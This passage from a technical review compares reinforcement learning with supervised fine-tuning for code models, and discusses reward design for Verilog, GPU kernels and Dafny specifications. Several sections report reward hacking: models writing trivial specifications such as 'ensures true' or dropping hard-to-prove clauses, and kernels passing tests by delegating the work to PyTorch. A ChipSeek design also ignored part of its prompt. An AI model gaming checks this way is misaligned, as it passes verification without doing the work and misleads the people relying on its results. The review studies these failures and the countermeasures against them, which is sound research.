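The SFT baseline started from the same pull requests. The same Llama model wrote the reasoning and the edits, guided by the developers' patch, and a filter removed incorrect samples. Wei and colleagues then mixed in general coding and conversation data to preserve other skills. On bug fixing, given the right files and one attempt per bug, the original model scored 5.4 per cent, the SFT model 29.6 and the reinforcement learning model 34.8.

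In the next table, HumanEval+ tests writing single functions, BigCodeBench-Hard writing programs that use libraries, and CRUXEval predicting a program's input or output. MMLU tests general knowledge. None of these benchmarks involves fixing reported bugs.

| Benchmark | Original model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
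| BigCodeBench-Hard, completion | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, inputs | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, outputs | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The reinforcement learning model did at least as well as the original on every row. Wei and colleagues wrote that SFT made the model worse on average, but this depends on how MATH is scored. Averaged over the five kinds of task, SFT lowers the score from 63.2 to 61.8 under the strict rule, which requires the answer in a particular format, but raises it from 64.7 to 65.4 under the lenient rule. On MATH, SFT trails reinforcement learning by 19.7 points with strict scoring and 2.0 points with lenient scoring.

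Studies in other fields have found similar results. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning beat SFT in legal translation. It also cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning did better on data that differed from the training data, including an 8-point advantage on medical questions. There are exceptions, such as a 2026 study of planning languages in which the gains from reinforcement learning did not transfer.

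### Yue and colleagues' case that RLVR only sharpens

A model's first-attempt score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by allowing many attempts at each problem. They reasoned that if RLVR teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts.

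Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The held-out problems in the table come from the same collection, while the MATH500 problems come from a different distribution.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
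| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell. To see how both can happen, suppose a base model solves problem A in 5 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves both. If training raises A to 90 per cent and lowers B to zero, average pass@1 rises from 3.5 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

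The table also shows that reinforcement learning can overfit. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones.

The results for code were similar. Yue and colleagues compared a 7B Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained on 12,000 programming problems. On about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained model 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model solved one that the original did not and missed four that the original solved. Yue and colleagues consider code a particularly reliable test because a model can hardly pass all the unit tests by guessing, although this assumes that the tests reject wrong programs.

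They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems. Reduced variety explains part of the loss at large $k$. When they made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, it did slightly better but still fell short of the base model.

Distillation is SFT on a stronger model's outputs. A 7B model fine-tuned this way on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored above its base model at every $k$, so in this experiment SFT extended what the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. This does not contradict Chu and colleagues, who measured whether a skill still works when the rules change, not how many problems a model can solve.

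The practical importance of the result depends on whether there is a way to identify the one correct answer among 256. This is often difficult in mathematics but easy for code with a trustworthy checker, since one can keep sampling until an output passes. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce, its main benefit for such code would be to reduce computation, though going from hundreds of attempts to a few is still a large reduction.

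### ProRL and other replies

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. The ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) paper argues that it can. Its full title, as cited in *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026), includes the claim that such training "expands reasoning boundaries in large language models". Longer training alone would probably not have reversed the decline in the table, where pass@256 was still falling at step 450. But 450 steps on one set of mathematics problems cannot show what a much longer run would do.

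*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of the diagnosis but disputes that the limit is permanent. Standard RLVR gets no signal from problems the model never solves, which are the ones where it most needs new ways of reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum can get past this limit. Under its strict criterion, problems that were unsolved with a large sampling budget must become solvable with the same budget.

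*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening can produce new abilities. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost never be enough. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the long problem 35 per cent of the time. By the pass@k test, the model has gained an ability, even though none of the individual steps is new.

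The same argument applies to partial credit, which helps only if passing the early checks makes a full solution more likely. But a program that compiles may be no closer to a correct algorithm.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* takes a position between the two sides, expressed in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

### When SFT generalises

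Other researchers questioned the claim that SFT memorises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, and that another influential comparison used only brief training. It adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it acquires new ones that transfer. The drops in performance that Chu and colleagues found are at least partly losses of old abilities, since the starting checkpoint could already navigate by "left" and "right".

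The choice of data also matters. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which SFT on reasoning with diverse prompts generalised better than reinforcement learning, and a finding that training on incorrect reasoning can improve results on tasks outside the training distribution. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the SFT data to try to make SFT generalise as well as reinforcement learning in models that handle both images and text.

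*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses a simplified theoretical model in which SFT generalises to shifted problems if the methods needed to solve them are common enough in the training data. Reinforcement learning explores and produces a more balanced spread of answers, which helps when the test problems need a method that is rare in that data. The result for reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' experiments, in which reinforcement learning reduced variety, so the theory may describe the effect of coverage on SFT better than it describes GRPO in practice.

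### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of the two methods should give both the same prompts and the same additional data. It should also give them equal computation, including the cost of generating outputs. Chu and colleagues' accounting shows how large that cost is. For a model with $N$ parameters, they count $6N$ operations for each token of training and $2N$ for each token of generation. In the card game, they estimate that reinforcement learning generates about six tokens for every token it trains on, so each training token costs

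$$6N + 6 \times 2N = 18N,$$

compared with $6N$ for SFT. With equal computation, SFT can therefore train on about three times as many tokens. That is not necessarily an advantage, because the extra training can cause overfitting. Researchers should also choose the best checkpoint for each method on separate validation tasks.

The most important control is a baseline made by sampling several outputs per prompt from the model, running the checker on them, and using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model on those that pass. DeepSeek-R1's filtering stage works in much the same way.

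The filtered baseline, SFT on the model's own outputs that passed the checks, is closely related to reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, failed outputs drop out of the basic policy gradient, leaving the SFT gradient on the outputs that passed. GRPO differs by making failed outputs less likely, adjusting for the difficulty of each prompt and drawing new samples as the model changes. If GRPO beats the filtered baseline with equal data and computation, the gain comes from these differences. If it beats SFT on expert answers but not the filtered baseline, the gain may come from training on text that the model already tends to write.

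Chu and colleagues gave SFT and reinforcement learning equal computation, but their main SFT runs used expert answers. Wei and colleagues had the model write its own SFT data, but it could see the developers' patch while writing, and they did not report equal computation. Gehring and colleagues' RLEF experiment came closer to a fair comparison for the 70B Llama model, because its SFT baseline used successful conversations that the model had produced itself. Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed that baseline. But the conversations all came from the original model, so the baseline was probably weaker than one that collects new successes as the model improves.

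## Gated rewards for chip designs and GPU code, 2025

Hardware engineers already worked with a series of checks, whereas most of the mathematics experiments had only one, which compared the final answer with the right one. Engineers usually describe a chip in a language such as Verilog. A compiler checks the syntax, and a simulator runs the design on the inputs in a testbench, the hardware equivalent of a test suite. A synthesis tool then translates the description into a network of logic gates, and further tools estimate the circuit's power, delay and area. In 2025 several teams used the results of these tools to compute rewards.

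### The general form of a gated reward

Suppose $K$ checks run in a fixed order, and let $c_k$ be 1 if the output passes check $k$ and 0 if it fails. With a positive weight $w_k$ for each check, a gated reward is

$$R = w_1c_1 + w_2c_1c_2 + \dots + w_K\,c_1c_2\cdots c_K.$$

Each product is 1 only if the output has passed that check and all the earlier ones. A design that compiles but fails in simulation earns only $w_1$, however small its circuit would have been. The last check can also be a measurement, such as speed, and a wrong program then earns nothing for being fast. PPOCoder's reward had no such gate, so a wrong program could outscore a correct one.

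The weights depend on what a method's designers want most. *Alpha-RTL* (2026), a later method for optimising chip designs, uses weights of 0.1 for syntax, 1 for function and 10 for power, delay and area, so efficiency dominates the reward once a design works. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) gives a reward of 0.90 to a correct program with no speedup and at most 1.30 to a fast one.

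Gates save computation because outputs that fail an early check never reach the slower tools. Suppose that compiling takes 0.1 seconds, simulation 1 second and synthesis 60 seconds, and that 60 per cent of designs compile and 30 per cent also pass simulation. The average time per design is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 60 = 18.7 seconds, compared with 61.1 seconds if every design went through all three tools. *ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time spent computing rewards by 93.5 per cent, but it also ran many checks in parallel, so the gates account for only part of the reduction.

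The last check can still require too much computation, so *AutoC2V* (2026) uses a learned model to predict the synthesis results of designs that pass the functional check. As a result, the last part of the reward is no longer strictly verifiable.

### ChipSeek's five kinds of reward

ChipSeek's gates check syntax, then function, then synthesis, and finally power, delay and area. A design earns 1 for syntax if it compiles, 1 for function if it passes every test in its testbench, and 1 for synthesis if the tools can turn it into a circuit. For power, delay and area, the reward is the reference design's value divided by the new design's value, so a design with half the reference's area earns 2 for area. The model also earns a format reward for writing out its reasoning before the code. GPT-5 wrote the testbenches, and a filter kept only those that the original design passed.

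Because these rewards have different scales, ChipSeek computes a separate GRPO advantage for each one and then adds the advantages:

$$A_i = \sum_{k}\alpha_k\hat{A}_i^{(k)} + w\,\hat{A}_i^{(\text{function})} + \sum_{m}p_m\hat{A}_i^{(m)}.$$

Here $k$ covers format, syntax and synthesis, and $m$ covers power, delay and area. The weight $\alpha_k$ is one minus the share of the training batch that passes check $k$, smoothed over time. Syntax has a weight of about 0.6 if 40 per cent of designs compile, and about 0.05 if 95 per cent do. The weights $p_m$ add up to 1 and depend on the prompt, which may, for example, ask for a small area.

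Training began with SFT on 29,127 examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, followed by reinforcement learning on 8,453 problems. On RTLLM v2.0, a benchmark of chip designs by human experts, SFT raised pass@5 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 53.1 to 68.5 per cent. But the designs became less efficient, with the product of power, delay and area, relative to the reference designs, rising from 1.04 to 1.31. Reinforcement learning raised pass@5 to 84.1 per cent and lowered the product to 0.88. The product covers only designs that work, so each model's average is over a somewhat different set of tasks.

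Chen and colleagues also removed one reward at a time. The full method had a pass@1 of 71.36 per cent and a product of 0.81 on this measure.

| Reward removed | Change in pass@1, points | Change in power × delay × area |
|---|---|---|
| Format | −10.00 | +0.08 |
| Syntax | −0.45 | +0.02 |
| Function | −14.31 | +0.56 |
| Synthesis | −0.22 | +0.05 |
| Power, delay and area | −1.36 | +1.10 |

The rewards for compiling and for being synthesisable hardly affected correctness. Most designs already compiled after SFT, so the syntax reward may have had little left to improve.

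A model could also earn the efficiency reward by exploiting quirks of one synthesis tool. Chen and colleagues therefore remeasured the designs with three other component libraries, a commercial synthesis tool and different optimisation settings. The product stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

In Chen and colleagues' main case study, the prompt describes a bit-shifting circuit and includes an instruction to build it from small selector modules. The trained model instead described the circuit's behaviour in a few lines and left the structure to the synthesis tool, which reduced the area by 13.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues present this as a successful optimisation, which it is for most purposes, but the model ignored part of the instructions. The reward could not penalise this because a testbench only compares outputs.

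### EARL and formal equivalence

*EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) used a proof as the last check. A design that does not compile earns nothing. The next check compares the module's name and ports (its connections to the rest of the chip) with the specification, and gives some credit for a partial match and more for a full one. This check comes early because neither a testbench nor another module can connect to a port with the wrong name. Finally, the tool eqy tries to prove that the design is equivalent to a reference design. A successful proof earns the maximum reward, and near-misses earn slightly less.

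Such a proof covers all inputs, as a Dafny proof does, but it compares the design with a complete reference design instead of postconditions. This largely avoids weak specifications, but it can reject a design that differs from the reference in a way the English description allowed.

EARL also restricts its updates to the 20 per cent of tokens in each response with the highest entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. It skips the rest because much of Verilog is boilerplate, and the model was nearly certain about more than 80 per cent of its tokens. The uncertain tokens tended to be words such as `if` and `always`, which determine when things happen in the circuit.

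With DeepSeek-Coder-7B as the base model, the full method raised pass@1 by 5.2 points over SFT. The ablations compare reinforcement learning algorithms and entropy thresholds, so they do not isolate the effect of the interface credit or the formal proof. The mask had a small effect. Compared with updating every token, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 and 0.8 points on the two parts of VerilogEval, the other standard Verilog benchmark. On RTLLM v1.1 it raised pass@5 from 62.0 to 68.9 per cent, a difference of two designs out of 29, and a much looser mask scored 72.4.

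EARL also uses DAPO's filter, which may be a poor match for EARL's reward. Shi and Gao keep a group only if some but not all of its rewards are above zero. Taken literally, this rule drops a group in which every design compiles and earns some interface credit, even if only one is functionally correct. Such groups would be especially useful, and they become more common as the model learns to write designs that compile.

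### Random simulation and generated testbenches

*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives no partial credit. A response gets a reward of 1 if it has the right format and its design agrees with the reference in simulation, and 0 otherwise. The simulator feeds the same random inputs to both designs, in 100 sequences of 1,000 steps. For circuits with memory, the framework first identifies how the clock and reset signals behave. It then tests the circuit twice, once with an orderly reset at the start and once with random resets.

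Random inputs can miss rare faults. If a circuit fails only for one value of a 32-bit input, 100,000 random inputs have about a 0.002 per cent chance of including that value. To estimate how much the simulation misses, Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle errors into working circuits with memory. The simulation detected 65 per cent of them, while testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3 detected 40 per cent. Those testbenches also rejected 7.6 per cent of correct designs, while the simulation rejected 0.3 per cent. Some of the inserted changes may not have affected the circuits' behaviour, so the true detection rates could be higher.

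Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VeriReason*, relied on generated testbenches, with at least 100 test cases per design. They checked that these testbenches accepted designs known to be good and rejected designs known to be bad. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 2.0 & \text{if the design passes its testbench,}\\ 0.1 + s & \text{if it only parses,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$, between 0 and 1, measures the similarity of its syntax tree to the reference's. PPOCoder also rewarded such similarity, but here a wrong design can earn at most 1.1, so it always scores below a correct one. Shi and Gao argue that a model can raise this kind of similarity score without making its designs work any better.

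The table gives pass@1 on VerilogEval-Human, a set of 156 tasks with descriptions by people. All three methods started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Method | Final check | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipSeek | Testbench, then efficiency | 27.8 | 34.7 | 62.2 |
| CodeV-R1 | Random simulation | 31.9 | 65.7 | 69.9 |
| VeriReason | Testbench | 23.9 | 43.4 | 47.9 |

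EARL, which started from a different model, reached 49.6.

ChipSeek gained the most from reinforcement learning, but its SFT stage had achieved the least. After SFT on 87,000 difficult examples, CodeV-R1 already exceeded ChipSeek's final score, and reinforcement learning with a binary reward then gave it the best result in the table. The training data differ too much to conclude that binary rewards are better in general, but the result does show that a strong model can do without partial credit once SFT has made successes common enough.

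CodeV-R1's gain from reinforcement learning also varied by benchmark. On RTLLM v1.1, pass@1 rose from 57.4 to 72.9 per cent. On the machine-written part of VerilogEval, pass@1 rose only from 76.2 to 76.5 per cent while pass@10 fell from 87.0 to 85.7, a pattern that resembles the sharpening Yue and colleagues described. On the human-written part, pass@10 rose by 2 points. The comparison with SFT was unequal because reinforcement learning took about 2,030 GPU-hours and SFT about 620.

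Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the reference designs need to be correct. For their main run they kept only 3,100 problems, on which DeepSeek-R1's solution agreed with the original design. In a second run they skipped that comparison and used DeepSeek-R1's answers as the references. Rewards were lower throughout the second run. But each run measured rewards on its own problems, so the difference may only mean that a wrong reference is hard to match.

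### TritonRL's separate rewards for plans and code

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying matrices, in parallel on a graphics processor. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to replace operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with faster kernels written in Triton, a Python-like language.

Tests alone are a poor reward for this task, because a model can pass them by calling PyTorch's own matrix multiplication and adding a Triton kernel that merely copies data. TritonRL therefore has a validity gate. One set of rules checks that the program contains a Triton kernel, and another checks that the program calls the kernel and looks for PyTorch operations doing the main computation. A language model also judges whether the kernel performs the task. This judge catches tricks that fixed rules would miss, but it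 makes the reward not fully verifiable. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) criticises it as imprecise and uses checks based on running the code instead.

A valid program has to compile and match the PyTorch version on five random inputs. TritonRL then gives different rewards to two parts of the response:

- The code tokens receive 1 if the program is valid and correct, and 0 otherwise.
- The plan tokens, the reasoning before the code, receive the speedup over PyTorch, up to a maximum of 2, if the program is valid and correct, and 0 otherwise.

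TritonRL rewards plans for speedup and code for correctness, so that good code is not penalised for carrying out a slow plan. Suppose that two of four programs are correct, with speedups of 1.6 and 0.8, and two are wrong. Subtracting the group mean gives the plans advantages of +1.0, +0.2, −0.6 and −0.6, and gives the code +0.5 for each correct program and −0.5 for each wrong one. A good plan still gets a reward of 0 if the code contains a mistake, which is partly why TritonRL multiplies the plan updates by 0.1.

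The next table shows pass@10 on KernelBench, first for tasks with a single operation and then for tasks that combine several. Reinforcement learning used only single-operation tasks, so the second kind is an out-of-distribution test for it. The last column counts correct programs without checking that they do the computation in Triton.

| Model | Single operation | Combined operations | Combined, without the functional check |
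|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 0 | 56 |
| After SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 54 | 13 | 67 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78 | 23 | 77 |
| AutoTriton, an earlier model | 57 | 1 | 94 |

Almost all of AutoTriton's 94 per cent came from programs that used PyTorch for the main work. TritonRL's reinforcement learning improved both scores for combined operations by 10 points, so the 54-point gap between them did not shrink. The model had apparently learned to write more working kernels for those tasks but still used the shortcut. The benchmark scores and the training reward depend on the same kind of judge, so its errors could inflate both.

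Woo and colleagues compared the split reward with a uniform one, in which every token receives the same mixture of correctness and speedup. The model trained with the split reward solved 78 per cent of the single-operation tasks, while those trained with uniform rewards solved 65 to 75 per cent, depending on the mixture. The split-reward model wrote a kernel faster than PyTorch's for 36 per cent of tasks, against 35 per cent for the best uniform reward. Models trained with two of the uniform mixtures wrote kernels at least twice as fast as PyTorch's for slightly more tasks than the split-reward model did.

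Another of their experiments suggests that the split may not explain the gain in correctness. When they rewarded both plan and code for speedup but still updated the plan at one-tenth strength, the model again solved 78 per cent. With a uniform speedup reward, which differs only in updating the plan at full strength, it solved 65 per cent. The weaker plan updates therefore account for the whole 13-point difference in that comparison, and giving the code its own reward added only 3 points to the share of faster kernels.

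Results on this benchmark have since improved greatly. CUDA Agent, which writes code in the older language CUDA, beat PyTorch's default speed on 99 per cent of the single-operation tasks, according to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

### How GRPO magnifies small credits

A credit of 0.1 for compiling looks negligible next to 1.0 for a full pass. Under GRPO it often isn't. Suppose that three of eight rollouts compile and earn 0.1, and the other five earn 0. The mean is 0.0375 and the standard deviation is 0.0484, so the advantages are

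$$\frac{0.1-0.0375}{0.0484}\approx +1.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.0375}{0.0484}\approx -0.77.$$

In a group without a full success, the size of the credit makes no difference to the advantages, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. Raising the credit to 1.0 would multiply every reward in the group by ten, but it would also multiply the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the factor cancels.

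If one of the five failures becomes a full pass, the mean rises to 0.1625 and the standard deviation to 0.320.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage if none passes fully | Advantage if one passes fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every check | 1.0 | – | +2.62 |
| Only compiles | 0.1 | +1.29 | −0.20 |
| Does not compile | 0 | −0.77 | −0.51 |

Merely compiling now has a negative advantage. More generally, suppose that one rollout in a group of $G$ earns 1, $c$ rollouts earn a partial credit $a$, and the rest earn 0. The partial successes have a positive advantage only if $a$ exceeds the mean, $(1+ca)/G$, which means

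$$a > \frac{1}{G-c}.$$

With $G=8$ and $c=3$, the threshold is 0.2. A credit of 0.1 is below it, but VeriReason's credits can be well above it. For example, if one design passes and earns 2.0, three wrong designs with a similarity of 0.8 earn 0.9 each, and the other four earn 0, the three designs that earn 0.9 each have an advantage of about +0.46, so training makes them more likely even though the gate ranks them below the correct design.

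On hard tasks, where full passes are rare, GRPO can thus spend many updates teaching the model to write code that compiles. This stops once all eight rollouts compile and earn the same reward. By then the model may have learned an easy way to do this, such as writing a module with the right ports and almost no logic.

The same effect appears in other fields. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on recommendation systems, shows that when rewards average the votes of 40 people, a single vote can receive the same advantage as a unanimous one. Training with such rewards diverged in one run but worked with a different model and a control on output length, so the paper treats the effect as a worst case. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) makes the same point about agents: capping what a small extra reward adds to the total does not cap its effect on the advantage.

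One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. TritonRL does this, as does the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). In the first example, compiling then gives an advantage of +0.0625, a tenth of what full credit would give. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this change helped with noisy rewards but made little difference with sparse, exact ones.

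It can also make a minor reward too weak to learn from. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format. The model produced the right format 76 per cent of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO, and never when trained with GRPO without the division. When each reward was normalised separately, the model produced the right format 81 per cent of the time and had the highest accuracy.

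VeriReason's choice of training problems is a partial safeguard. Before training, Wang, Sun and colleagues sampled eight designs for each problem and dropped problems whose rewards had a mean below 0.3 or a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. A problem with rewards like those in the first example would meet both criteria for removal, but similar groups can still occur during training.

ChipSeek also normalises each reward separately, and its falling weights address the problem more directly. If 95 per cent of the designs in a batch compile, the +1.29 for compiling shrinks to about +0.06. When Chen and colleagues kept the weights constant, pass@5 on RTLLM v2.0 fell from 84.1 to 72.5 per cent. Summing the rewards before normalising them, as most gated methods do, also lowered it, to 78.1 per cent.

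## Rewarding specifications that are both true and informative, July 2025 to April 2026

The hardware rewards compared each design with something fixed in advance, such as a testbench or a reference design. In specification synthesis, the model receives a working program and writes the specification that the verifier will check it against. The model can easily pass this check by writing the postcondition `ensures true`. Every program meets this postcondition, so Dafny always accepts it, but callers can't rely on it for anything. Tan encountered the same weakness in specifications that came with the training tasks, but here the model writes the weak specifications itself.

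### Soundness and completeness

A specification can go wrong in two directions, and Huang and colleagues define both of them with sets. They consider deterministic programs, which always return the same output for the same input. Let $B_P$ be the set of input-output pairs $(x,y)$ that the program can produce, and let $B_S$ be the set of pairs that the specification admits:

$$B_S=\{(x,y) : \mathrm{Pre}(x)\Rightarrow\mathrm{Post}(x,y)\}.$$

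If an input violates the precondition, the specification makes no demand on the output, so $B_S$ contains every pair with that input. The specification is sound if

$$B_P\subseteq B_S,$$

which means that it allows everything the program does. It is complete if

$$B_S\subseteq B_P,$$

which means that it allows nothing else.

A Dafny proof establishes only soundness. The postcondition `ensures true` admits all pairs, so it is sound for every program, and so is any specification with the precondition `requires false`. With no precondition, `ensures false` admits no pairs, so it is complete for every program and sound for none. A trivial specification can therefore maximize a reward that measures only soundness or only completeness.

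No general procedure decides whether a specification is complete, but one can test it on examples. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, started from known correct input-output pairs, changed the outputs, and used Dafny to check whether the specification still held. His completeness score is the fraction of changed pairs that the specification rejects. In one example, a method had to return the elements that two arrays share, which were 4 and 5. The specification required every returned element to occur in both arrays but did not require the method to return all such elements, so it accepted the incomplete answers [4] and [5]. Its score was 0.6, although human reviewers had labelled it strong.

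Lahiri used the score to evaluate specifications, not to train models. The score is only an estimate, since a specification can reject every wrong output in the examples and still accept another. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), which changes the program instead of the output, likewise treats its completeness score as a proxy.

### Re:Form's subset reward

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to Dafny programs. Their dataset has 20,000 programs, most translated from Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the translations and the reference specifications, and nobody annotated individual programs by hand. When Dafny rejected a program, Claude received the error messages and tried again, up to ten times.

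Yan and colleagues used 3,000 programs for SFT (an appendix gives 5,000), another 4,500 for reinforcement learning with GRPO, and 512 for an in-distribution test. They kept SFT small so that it would teach Dafny's syntax and basic semantics and leave the rest to exploration. They cited Chu and colleagues' argument that SFT memorises, and also worried that a model heavily trained with SFT would learn less during reinforcement learning. The models wrote only code, with no reasoning before it.

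The first version of the reward had two parts. A syntax reward depended on whether the annotated program compiled, and a verification reward on whether Dafny could prove it. The models learned to collect the second by leaving out clauses that were hard to prove. Yan and colleagues then added a subset reward, which requires the new specification to be at least as strong as the reference. Dafny has to prove two implications:

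$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow\mathrm{Pre}_{\text{new}},$$

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow\big(\mathrm{Post}_{\text{new}}\Rightarrow\mathrm{Post}_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first implication means that the new specification covers every input the reference covers. The second means that, on those inputs, the new postcondition is at least as strong as the reference's.

Suppose the reference for `Max` requires a non-empty array and ensures that the result is an element of the array and that no element exceeds it. A candidate with the precondition `a.Length > 1` fails the first check because it excludes arrays with one element. A candidate that doesn't require the result to be an element fails the second because it allows 100 as the answer for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The trivial precondition `requires false` also fails the first check, and the trivial postcondition `ensures true` fails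 the second.

The two implications together guarantee that every pair the new specification admits is also one that the reference admits. To see this, take a pair that satisfies the new specification. If its input violates the reference's precondition, the reference admits the pair automatically. If the input meets that precondition, the first implication says that it meets the new precondition too. The output must then satisfy the new postcondition, and by the second implication it satisfies the reference's postcondition. A specification that passes both this check and verification therefore obeys

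$$B_P\subseteq B_{\text{new}}\subseteq B_{\text{ref}}.$$

### Higher verification rates with weaker specifications

The table shows results on the in-distribution test as percentages of programs, with one attempt per program. The last column gives the percentage with specifications at least as strong as the reference, which Yan and colleagues call the spec superiority rate.

| Model and training | Compiles | Verifies | At least as strong as the reference |
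|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, SFT | 88.7 | 48.0 | 26.6 |
| 3B, verification reward | 98.8 | 85.2 | 30.7 |
| 3B, with subset reward | 97.7 | 75.0 | 44.7 |
| 14B, SFT | 94.3 | 62.9 | 34.2 |
| 14B, verification reward | 99.4 | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| 14B, with subset reward | 99.0 | 85.9 | 55.3 |

The paper's training curves show the superiority rate falling as training went on under the verification reward alone, but the table puts it slightly above SFT. Both can be true if the rate rose before declining, or if the table uses an early checkpoint, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The decline in quality is clearer relative to the number of verified programs. After SFT, the 14B model produced 54 strong specifications for every 100 that verified. The verification reward lowered this to 40, and the subset reward raised it to 64.

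Some of the specifications that the verification reward encouraged were empty, such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`. Others looked more relevant. One postcondition, for a method that converts a formula into a list of tokens, required each token to be a number "or true", which always holds. Another program searched a grid for a princess. With the verification reward, the model's specification guaranteed only that the returned coordinates were at least −1 and smaller than the size of the grid. With the subset reward, it guaranteed that the returned cell contained the princess or, if both coordinates were −1, that the grid had no princess. Claude's reference assumed that the grid contained one.

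The subset reward removed most of the empty specifications but not the weak ones. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of the trained 3B model. The specification was too weak in 60, Dafny could not prove it in 51, and it was trivial in only 4.

### The pass@128 result

Yue and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt scores but lowered the share of problems a model could solve in hundreds of attempts. Yan and colleagues found no such loss. With 128 attempts per program, their models trained with reinforcement learning still did better than the SFT models in both verification and specification strength.

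The result depended on an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the model for keeping its choice of tokens varied. Without the bonus, the trained models could not exceed the SFT model's best of 16 attempts. However, the bonus made training unstable, and it collapsed after about 100 steps. The bonus also caused about 80 per cent of outputs to continue after the program had ended, compared with about 1 per cent after SFT.

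Yan and colleagues also looked for postconditions that the SFT model had never found. They combined all the postconditions from its 128 attempts at a program and used Dafny to check whether a new postcondition added anything to them. For about 8 per cent of programs, at least one of the trained model's 128 attempts contained such a postcondition. In a variant trained without the verification reward, the figure was over 17 per cent. Requiring a proof apparently led the model to write more cautious postconditions.

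This is evidence that reinforcement learning can find specifications that the starting model can't. But it doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who compared trained models with pretrained base models. Yan and colleagues compared theirs with SFT models deliberately trained on few examples, which left more for reinforcement learning to discover. Their base models were unsuitable for the comparison because they could hardly write Dafny, with the 14B one producing a verified program in 2.5 per cent of cases.

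### DafnyComp as a test of composition

To test under distribution shift, Yan and colleagues built DafnyComp, a benchmark of programs in which several functions call one another. They took functions with one input, one output and fairly complicated control flow from solutions to LeetCode programming problems. Claude combined them into larger Python programs and translated those into Dafny, with up to ten rounds of repair. The benchmark includes only programs that passed verification.

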